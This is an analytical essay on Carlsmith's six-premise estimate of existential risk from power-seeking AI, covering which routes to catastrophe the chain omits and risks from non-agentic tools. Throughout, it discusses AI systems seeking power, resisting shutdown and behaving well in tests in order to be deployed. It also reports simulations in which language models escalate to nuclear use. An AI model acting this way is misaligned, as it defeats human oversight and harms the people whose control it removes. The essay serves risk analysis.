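# Routes to AI catastrophe that a chain of premises leaves out or counts twice

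## The six-premise argument and what it sets out to estimate

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors with a future worth far less than the ones once open to them. For more than a decade, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one. In the usual argument, people build machines that plan better than they do, the machines pursue aims that nobody intended, and people permanently lose control of them. The probability of this whole sequence is hard to estimate directly because so much has to happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied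 the probabilities. The result was about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see it.

The 5% covers only one kind of danger. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists several pathways that researchers discuss: misuse by people with bad intentions, loss of control over the systems themselves, and harmful interactions among many systems. Misaligned power-seeking, the subject of the six premises, is one class of loss of control. Hadshar summarizes the case for it in four steps: sufficiently capable systems arrive, some develop goals at odds with human goals, some of those seek power, and humanity is disempowered. Carlsmith divides the argument into more steps, and much depends on how he defines his terms.

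### The premises and their terms

The argument concerns APS systems, which stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent how gaining or keeping power over people would help those plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify for that reason alone, because an APS system must make plans in order to achieve an objective it has. A system would count as strategically aware if it could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if someone tried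 to switch it off, and used the answer in its planning.

The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave this 65%, based on forecasts of AI progress that he and his colleagues had collected. He then gave 80% to the second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build them. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, they have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. Similarly, people might build systems that plan and are strategically aware because that is the easiest way to get useful work done. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of narrower systems do the work instead.

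The third premise concerns alignment. Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned when it departs from what the designers intended because of problems with the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money and misjudges a stock has failed, but its behaviour is not misaligned. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

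Most misaligned behaviour does not threaten anyone's long-term future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A in certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. Misaligned power-seeking means actively trying to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

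A system is *practically PS-aligned* ("PS" for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it will in fact receive. Full PS-alignment requires this for every input that the laws of physics allow. If the grid system would resist a shutdown only during a kind of storm that never comes, it is practically but not fully PS-aligned. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends on circumstances as well as on the system, so designers can achieve it by fixing the system's objectives, limiting its capabilities, or controlling the inputs it receives.

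The premise is that practically PS-aligned APS systems will be much harder to build than systems that would seek power if deployed but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave it 40%. He expected full alignment to be very difficult but was much less sure about practical alignment, since training might remove most observable power-seeking and testing might expose the rest. He weighed this against the possibility that systems might behave well in tests in order to be deployed, and that decision-makers might misjudge how far they can control a profitable product.

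The next premise is that some deployed systems (roughly, those that have left testing and gained influence in the real world) will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together will cause more than $1 trillion of harm in 2021 dollars. This threshold separates high-impact failures from minor ones. Carlsmith puts Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, Chernobyl at about $770 billion, and Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion. The threshold applies to total harm, so a hundred thefts and acts of sabotage costing $10 billion each would reach it. He gave this premise 65%. He doubted it partly because of warning shots, which are failures in weaker systems that people catch and correct, and which might prompt them to act before the damage reached this size. The systems might also have abilities or time horizons too limited to cause so much harm, and the people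 and organisations involved would have strong incentives to prevent such costly mistakes.

The next premise is that the power-seeking scales up beyond a trillion dollars of damage until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%). Either one dominant system or many competing ones could do this. Carlsmith points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. He thought it quite possible, but far from certain, that humanity would respond effectively after damage on the trillion-dollar scale.

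The last premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Covid-19 does not qualify, despite the harm it did, because societies could recover. Permanent loss of control could qualify even if billions of people lived on. The remaining 5% allows for the chance that the AI systems in charge would create a good future by themselves. The premise covers only disempowerment that people did not choose, and Carlsmith leaves open that sharing power with AI systems, deliberately and with full understanding, might be right.

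### From six credences to one number

Thorstad (2026) gives the premises short labels in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The right-hand column of the table shows how many of 1,000 imagined futures remain after each premise.

| Premise | In plain words | Credence, given the earlier premises | Futures left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
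| 2. Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
| 4. Power-Seeking | Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| 5. Disempowerment | This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 54 |
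| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

Fifty-one futures in a thousand is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%.

The arithmetic rests on conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the A-futures in which B is also true:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Apply the same step again for each further premise and it becomes the chain rule:

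P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 and … and 5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The product is the probability that all six premises are true together. The rule does not require the premises to be independent, because each factor takes the earlier premises as given. But whoever supplies the numbers must actually make those assumptions. The 40% for Disempowerment is a judgement about a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Somebody who thinks such a world very unlikely can still accept the 40%. Without that condition, the figure should be far lower, since most futures never reach that point.

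Carlsmith asks readers to treat these estimates as tentative. His low-end and high-end values for the premises give products of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. To check whether the number of steps affected the result, he also recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He admits that this is only modest reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

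In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing a new credence for any single premise. *Summary*, a digest of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had put the first weakly general AI system in 2038, but by September 2023 put it in 2027. Earlier timing cannot explain the whole revision, because raising Possibility to 100% and leaving the other five credences unchanged gives a product of only 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about power-seeking that falls outside the chain.

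Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length, as he announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) published the result as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. The chapter keeps all six premises, each still conditional on the ones before. *Summary*, which covers the shorter version, again gives an overall figure of more than 10% but no credences for the individual premises. The 2021 report gives a credence for each one.

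### Why the argument centres on power-seeking

Many AI failures could do serious harm without the system seeking power. Carlsmith sets these aside, which strongly affects what the 5% includes. He reasons that a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and will not fight to keep that power when people try to stop it. The flawed grid system can black out town B but can do little else, and engineers who notice the problem can replace it. He therefore finds it hard to see how people would fail to notice, contain and correct such a problem before it reached an existential scale. He compares it to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A capable system that wanted to stay in control would work against efforts to correct it.

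The standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so agents with very different objectives will tend to seek it. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team earned reward for handling the objects. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Controlling the objects helped both teams, so both learned to do it. This is a toy case, and Carlsmith grants that nobody knows how much planning the agents were doing.

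Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, much less that it will do so to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that the familiar examples of AI systems with badly wrong goals come mostly from simple programs. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

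The bank example is persuasive, and Carlsmith had already conceded part of the point. He allows that training might produce systems that never even consider plans for gaining power, and he names instrumental convergence as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. The GPT-4o exchange is weaker evidence, because a capable system that did want power would also know which answer its questioner hoped to hear. A good answer therefore doesn't establish what the system would do with real opportunities. Anyone Thorstad persuades should lower their credences in Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, perhaps drastically. That would reduce the estimate for this one kind of catastrophe without changing the estimates for others.

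The argument leaves out catastrophes in futures where at least one of the six premises is false, for example because no APS system is involved or no system ever makes a bid for power. These futures are among the 949 in every thousand that the premises exclude, so the 5%, which Carlsmith calls a lower bound, doesn't include their probability.

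## How a chain of premises leaves routes uncounted

A conclusion can be true even when some of the premises behind it are false. Suppose someone estimates the risk of a house fire by multiplying the probabilities that the cook leaves the stove on, that something beside it catches light, and that nobody is home to put it out. The product may be a good estimate for fires that start on the stove, but it leaves out fires caused by faulty wiring, however accurate those probabilities are. Carlsmith raises this worry about multi-step arguments in general and then concedes that it applies to his own.

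*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, a disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. The entry gives the six premises as its example of a conjunctive model. It also says that real disasters can combine the two patterns. For example, one might happen if conditions A and B both hold, or if C holds without them. An estimate of the total risk therefore has to include the probability of a disaster in which the six premises do not all hold.

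### Sorting futures by the first false premise

Six premises that can each be true or false allow 64 combinations, and all six are true in only one of them. Nobody could sensibly estimate the other 63 one at a time. A simpler method is to sort futures by the first premise in the chain that is false. Every future then belongs to exactly one of seven cases: premise 1 is false, or premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false, and so on to the case in which all six are true.

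Let C stand for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2070, T for the case in which all six premises are true, and Fₖ for the case in which premise k is the first false one. Because the seven cases cover every future without overlapping, their contributions add up:

P(C) = P(T) + P(F₁) × P(C | F₁) + P(F₂) × P(C | F₂) + … + P(F₆) × P(C | F₆)

P(T) needs no further factor. The sixth premise is that the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, so when all six hold, C has happened.

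The credences already given for the premises fix the size of each case. If pₖ is the credence in premise k given the earlier ones, then

P(Fₖ) = p₁ × … × pₖ₋₁ × (1 − pₖ)

The first two premises hold and the third, Alignment Difficulty, fails in 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 31.2% of futures. In these futures, people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, but safe ones are not much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.

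The six new factors, P(C | Fₖ), are the chances of an AI catastrophe in each kind of future that the chain sets aside. The 5% equals the total risk only if all six are zero. The table shows the result if each is 2% instead, first with the 2021 credences and then with the first two premises treated as certain. Both calculations are illustrations, and the 2% is arbitrary.

| First false premise | Share of futures, 2021 credences | Points added at 2% | Share of futures, premises 1 and 2 certain | Points added at 2% |
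|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 35.0% | 0.70 | 0% | 0 |
| 2. Incentives | 13.0% | 0.26 | 0% | 0 |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 31.2% | 0.62 | 60.0% | 1.20 |
| 4. Power-Seeking | 7.3% | 0.15 | 14.0% | 0.28 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 8.1% | 0.16 | 15.6% | 0.31 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| None: all six true | 5.1% | counted already | 9.9% | counted already |
| Total added | | 1.9 | | 1.8 |

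With the 2021 credences, the chain gives a 5.1% risk of catastrophe. A 2% chance of catastrophe by uncounted routes in the remaining futures, nearly 95% of the total, adds 1.9 points and raises the risk to 7.0%. If that chance were 5.4%, the uncounted routes would add as much risk as the chain itself.

Carlsmith writes that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. That is reasonable and fits the illustration, since a 2% chance of catastrophe is far less worrying than a certain one. But there are so many futures with a 2% chance that together they add more than a third to the headline figure.

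A single rate of remaining risk for all six cases is certainly too simple, because the risk can differ between them. If Possibility is false, nobody can affordably build an APS system before 2070, which removes many of the ways AI could do lasting harm. If Disempowerment is the first false premise, AI systems have done more than a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, and people have managed to keep or regain control. People in that world may be better prepared than we are, but they have also shown that they will deploy dangerous systems.

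The second run accounts for changes since 2021. Companies now build and sell capable AI agents, so it sets Possibility and Incentives to 100%. The other four credences need no correction for this, because Carlsmith gave them on the assumption that the first two premises hold, though what people have since learned about alignment might change them. The product nearly doubles, to 9.9%. The probability of futures outside the chain falls only from 94.9% to 90.1%, so the 2% rate still adds 1.8 points.

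The distribution changes much more, with two thirds of the futures outside the chain now failing at Alignment Difficulty, compared with one third before. An estimate of the uncounted risk therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be if capable agents were common and reasonably easy to align. That world could still be dangerous, because the premise concerns only the relative difficulty of building two kinds of system. Even if the premise is false, some people might still build the dangerous kind or use well-aligned systems for terrible ends.

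The shares also depend on the order of the premises. If Alignment Difficulty came first, more futures would fail there and fewer at Possibility. The total would stay the same, as long as the new conditional credences described the same beliefs.

### What each clause leaves out

A premise can fail because of a single phrase. Five phrases in Carlsmith's wording account for many of the exclusions.

| Clause | What it means | What it leaves out |
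|---|---|---|
| "planning" | The system plans in order to achieve objectives | Harm from systems that predict, classify or react without pursuing an objective |
| "unintended" | The designers did not want the behaviour; lying, theft and resisting shutdown normally qualify | Power that a system gains because its designers built it to gain power for them |
| "because of problems with their objectives" | The system competently pursues something the designers did not want | Disasters in which the system pursues the intended aim but holds false beliefs or lacks skill |
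| "deployed" | The system is out of testing and has influence, even if only through people who follow its instructions | Power-seeking that does its damage during training or testing |
| "attractive to deploy" | Profit, prestige, strategic advantage or some other benefit tempts people to use the system, at least on the surface | A dangerous system that nobody wants to release but that gets out anyway |

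Some of these clauses exclude less than they seem to. Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of parts that do not plan. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's strategic work with several systems: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. None of these systems is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they count as a planner. A system that only answers questions can also count, if it plans how to reach its answers.

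The word "unintended" also covers more than accidents. If designers think a system will probably seek power, do not want it to, and release it anyway, Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as unintended. He admits that this choice is not especially principled. His argument therefore covers reckless releases but not systems deliberately designed to seek power.

Alignment in this sense is a relation between a system and whoever designed it, and it does not depend on whether the system's goals are good for anyone else. In one of Carlsmith's footnotes, Bob cares only about making as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who cares about the same thing. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to make paperclips, even if his efforts end up killing Bob. A system that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned in the same way, and its actions would not count as misaligned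 power-seeking however much power it gathered.

Carlsmith has no rigorous test for when behaviour comes from a system's objectives rather than from some other fault. He suggests that, if necessary, one could set alignment aside and consider unintended behaviour in general, or even catastrophic behaviour of any origin. That would include many of the excluded routes. But instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect catastrophe only from systems that plan in pursuit of objectives, so broadening the premises would require new reasons for the probabilities assigned to them.

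The date restricts the estimate as well. Carlsmith notes that a later deadline than 2070 would raise his numbers.

### Missed routes and routes out of scope

The chain of six premises leaves out two kinds of catastrophe. In a missed route, AI systems seek power in misaligned ways and permanently disempower humanity, which is the kind of catastrophe the chain is meant to estimate, but this happens even though one of the premises is false. Other catastrophes are out of scope because they are of a different kind, which the estimate was never meant to include.

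The 5% is a lower bound even for existential catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because the premises leave out some routes. Carlsmith gives three examples in a footnote. First, a dangerous APS system might enter the world unintentionally, even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. If no dangerous system looked attractive, Alignment Difficulty is false, because that premise compares safe systems with dangerous ones that people are tempted to use. Second, people might build and deploy dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, which makes Incentives false. Third, systems that don't meet the APS definition might still seek power.

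In the third example, the first false premise depends on what happens with APS systems. If nobody can build them, it is Possibility. If people can build them but have little reason to, it is Incentives. If APS systems exist and behave well while some lesser system seizes power, it is Power-Seeking. Sorting whole futures by their first false premise can therefore put the same type of story in several of the six cases.

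Readers proposed further examples under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum post in which Carlsmith invited comments on his draft. One commenter described a teenager who builds a misaligned APS system in a basement. In this scenario, society at large finds alignment easy, so Alignment Difficulty is false, but powerful AI has become so easy to build that people can do it without taking even the precautions that self-interest would recommend. The commenter distinguished this from misuse because the teenager is reckless and does not want to destroy anything, but granted that the line is blurry.

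To allow for missed routes, Carlsmith says he would probably raise his 5% estimate by "a percentage point or two". He calls this adjustment especially unprincipled and says differences of this size are too small to be meaningful given the uncertainty in his estimate. The adjustment covers only scenarios centred on misaligned power-seeking. In a footnote, he excludes scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong human actors and those in which misalignment leads to existential catastrophe without any power-seeking. He gives no number for either.

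One or two percentage points spread over the 94.9% of futures outside the chain give an average chance of catastrophe of 1.1% to 2.1%. The illustrative 2% was meant to cover every kind of AI catastrophe, but the missed routes alone could account for all of it. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's adjustment and also thinks that misuse or a slow loss of human influence has a real chance of ending in existential catastrophe needs a rate above 2%.

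### Whether the omission matters

The omission may be small, because most catastrophes of this kind would make the premises true anyway. If AI systems permanently disempower humanity, they will almost certainly have done more than a trillion dollars of damage. They must also have been capable enough to succeed, which is most of what Possibility requires. Although 63 of the 64 combinations contain a false premise, nearly all of the probability of catastrophe might still lie in the one in which every premise is true.

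A rearranged formula makes this precise. Since the six premises together guarantee a catastrophe, P(T) equals P(C) multiplied by the share of catastrophes in which all six are true, and so

P(C) = P(T) / P(T | C)

If nine in ten catastrophes satisfy all six premises, the 5.1% becomes 5.7%. If only half do, it becomes 10.3%.

In his replies under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith argued that a high share of catastrophes from power-seeking AI satisfy all six premises. He wrote that basically any scenario of this kind implies the last three premises, and that the first is a fairly weak requirement. That leaves Incentives and Alignment Difficulty as the main premises that could be false while the catastrophe still happens. He did not think such scenarios made up more than about half of the risk, and he asked readers who disagreed to describe the ones they had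 in mind. Half is a generous upper limit, because it would double his estimate. Adding only a percentage point or two to his estimate implies that between 72% and 84% of these catastrophes satisfy all six premises.

The Alignment Difficulty premise is the weakest point in this defence. Humanity could lose control to agent-like behaviour that emerges from a large network of AI systems, even if each system is aligned on its own. This would be a takeover even though the premise, as worded, is false. In the second run of the table, this is the first premise to fail in 60% of all futures, so even a modest chance of catastrophe in those futures has a large effect on the total.

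The defence also applies only to misaligned power-seeking. The claim that a catastrophe implies the last three premises is plausible for missed routes of that kind but fails for many others. If a dictator uses obedient AI systems to take permanent control of the world, people lose power, but no system has sought power against its designers' wishes, so the Power-Seeking premise can be false. If institutions gradually stop depending on people, people can lose power without any trillion-dollar failure.

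*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) argues that Carlsmith's six premises miss some routes to catastrophe. Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave the premises credences that multiply to about 69%. He put the true risk higher, partly because the breakdown technically excludes some catastrophes. He mostly had in mind systems that get out unintentionally and cases that violate a clause of some premise in a strange and surprising way. Carlsmith added the case where alignment turns out to be easy and people get it wrong anyway, but repeated that he did not expect such cases to make up more than half of the risk. The exact share matters less on Soares's numbers than on Carlsmith's, because futures in which a premise fails can add at most 31 percentage points to Soares's estimate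 but could in principle add almost 95 to Carlsmith's.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had built a chain of premises for catastrophe but none for survival. In his example of a survival chain, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently. He assigned these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, only to show the form of the argument, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. For instance, a competent response might take less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

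That answer applies the objection about uncounted routes to survival. The 22.5% is a lower bound on the chance of survival, just as the 5% is a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe. Subtracting either from 100% gives an upper bound on the opposite outcome. Someone could accept both chains without contradiction and still not know whether the risk of catastrophe is nearer 5% or 77.5%.

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument in positive terms and arrives at a 95% probability of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". Readers who overlook that qualification will mistake an upper bound on the probability of safety for an estimate of it. Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith frames the breakdown around how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he could frame it around how they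 might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this choice may lead Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers to underestimate the risk.

Another commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that definitions can also lower the apparent risk. If an author defines "existential risk from misaligned AI" narrowly, some dangers move into the wider category of AI risk in general, and the estimate for the narrow category falls. In an extreme case, if someone added a seventh premise that the systems which take over are humanoid robots, and gave it 50%, the product would drop from 5.1% to 2.6% although nobody had become any safer. The full formula would restore the missing 2.6 points because it also counts futures where only the robot premise is false, and catastrophe is certain in those futures. A reader who saw only the new product could not tell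 that it left them out.

The commenter suggested that Carlsmith publish, alongside his narrow estimate, his estimates for all AI-related existential risk and for existential risk from every source. This would also make comparisons between people more reliable, because some forecasters are more pessimistic than others about everything, and that affects the ratio between two of a person's estimates less than it affects either estimate alone.

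Another comment in the same thread questioned the line between AI systems and the people who control them. Carlsmith's draft listed eleven mechanisms by which an AI system could gain power, and the commenter thought ten of them would work equally well for a small group of people controlling advanced AI. Carlsmith replied that misuse worried him too and that the boundary can be blurry. He had left misuse out to focus on misalignment, which makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant, and he put off comparing the two risks. His choice of subject was legitimate and he stated it openly, but he gave no estimate alongside the 5% for the dangers he set aside.

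## Catastrophe from systems that are not agents

Software can help cause a disaster without pursuing any aim. For example, a program might propose protein designs or sound an alarm whenever a radar reading crosses a threshold. Carlsmith's argument covers only APS systems, so the probability he gets by multiplying the probabilities of his premises doesn't include catastrophes caused by simpler software.

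### Which systems count as agents

The planning clause excludes systems that only produce an output. Carlsmith lists translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond as tasks that don't seem to need planning. The clause also excludes systems that act by fixed rules, such as a thermostat, which has no model of the house that it could use to compare possible actions. The strategic-awareness clause also excludes planners with a narrow picture of the world. A self-driving car plans a route and predicts what nearby drivers will do, but it can't work out what it would gain from more computing power.

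It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system plans. In 2021 Carlsmith was unsure whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, weighs long-term consequences. A language model might also plan internally to predict text, and its outputs might not reveal this.

Carlsmith's argument still covers a system that divides its work among simple programs, since he counts his automated chief executive as a planner. People could keep some control by doing the job of one of its modules, such as checking that a proposal is legal. But Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them as the other modules become faster and human checks slow the work.

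Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought it might matter a great deal whether an AI is a single system or a collection of modules. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he pointed out that most engineering is a group effort. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, using many pieces of software, and he expected automated engineering to keep much of that structure. If he is right, large AI systems may resemble institutions more than minds, and serious misalignment may come from how people connect the modules rather than from how they train each one. Keeping humans in the loop would also be more promising. Garfinkel was generally more optimistic about a world in which only the whole collection seeks power, and Carlsmith agreed. But Carlsmith warned against concluding that modular systems avoid the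 problem, because much of the useful thinking would probably happen inside modules that people had trained rather than written by hand.

Garfinkel suggested that the definition of an APS system might exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models. Excluding such networks would make the concept clearer, but it would also lower Carlsmith's product without reducing the actual risk, because the product would no longer include a takeover by such a network.

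He also questioned whether dangerous behaviour requires planning. A chess program that never looks ahead will still learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games. A system could similarly pick up habits that bring it power without working out why they help. But it would have to learn them by trial and error, which Garfinkel compares to a Bond villain learning to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle, and somebody would probably notice the early attempts. A takeover by a system that cannot plan therefore seems unlikely, but a non-agentic system could contribute to a catastrophe without taking over.

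### Design tools and biological weapons

Biological design tools are AI models that predict what a change to a biological sequence will do, or propose new sequences. They might make it easier to design a pathogen more dangerous than those found in nature. For a catastrophe to follow, someone would have to produce the pathogen and release it, on purpose or by accident, and it would have to spread faster than societies could respond.

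*AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) describes the findings of a US National Academies committee. In March 2025 the committee concluded that no available tool could design a completely new virus, and it knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It found that tools could already design toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. It also considered physically producing a design to be a significant barrier.

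Within six months, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported a result that seemed to make part of this assessment out of date. They used AI models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they synthesized nearly 300 of these genomes, and 16 produced viable viruses that killed certain strains of *E. coli*. Viruses that infect humans were deliberately left out of the models' training data. Two public health researchers, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, warned that further training could partly undo this precaution, though they thought it unclear how easy this would be.

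The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, argues that the viruses were not really novel, because the models' training data included close relatives of the template virus. The blogger compares this to training a language model on many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, giving it the opening line, and getting back a poem about a man and an albatross. The objection is fair but only somewhat reassuring, since a modified version of a known human virus could be dangerous enough. It is more reassuring that a virus that kills bacteria in a laboratory is a long way from one that could cause a pandemic.

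Many of the more worrying biological AI tools are easy to obtain. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools that placed 13 in the highest-concern category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a matching share, 23%, for tools with high misuse potential, and says that 61.5% of these were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. It also cites a survey that found any safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

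Recent US rules focus on the physical step. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a policy from November 2026 under which anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the order. The duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Checking at this step is reasonable because a design does no harm until somebody makes it, but safety then depends heavily on one barrier.

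A pandemic that began this way would not involve an AI system seeking power. If the first three premises were true and no other system sought power, Power-Seeking would be the first false premise. The first false premise would instead be Alignment Difficulty if capable agents existed but were easy to align, or Possibility if nobody could affordably build such agents by 2070.

### Decision support in a nuclear crisis

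In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile launches and reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. The system had no objectives, but its error could have contributed to a nuclear war if Soviet leaders had believed the warning and launched a strike within minutes, and the United States had retaliated.

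AI could make such mistakes more likely even if people keep the final decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will make that decision. But AI systems may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. To find out what current language models would recommend, the researchers wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, varied the country and some of the wording, and put every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

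In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The advice was also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, and the study has no answers from human experts to compare with. The inconsistency is harder to excuse, because a leader who asks once can't know that another run would have given different advice.

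In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a more active role by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

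| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Accidents in the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive action. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such accidents, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

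These rates differ greatly from the 2% in the study by Jensen and colleagues, partly because they count games rather than single answers. The games averaged about 16 turns, and an independent 2% chance on each turn would give a 28% chance over a whole game. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different models and the design of the game, which gave each side a rival to beat and, in 12 of the 21 games, a deadline. Neither study shows how often a real government would receive or follow such advice.

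The models in Payne's games forecast their rivals' moves, tracked reputations and bluffed, which simple tools don't do. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once a conflict reached nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. The simulation encouraged some of this by requiring a forecast and allowing announcements to differ from actions. The models can still count as planners, because Carlsmith includes systems that plan only after someone gives them a task. Within the game, they come close to meeting both the planning and the strategic-awareness clauses. Jensen and colleagues' models are nearer to tools, since each answered one question and had no further part in events. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so whether a language model acts as an agent depends partly on how people use it.

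A war that followed from an AI system's advice could fall outside the six premises even if the system were an agent. A warning program that misreads an image has made an error, and an adviser that recommends escalation to achieve the victory its user asked for is pursuing its assigned aim. In either case, if the earlier premises held, Power-Seeking would be the first false one. This would change if the adviser gave winning more weight than its designers intended, because the fault would then lie in its objectives.

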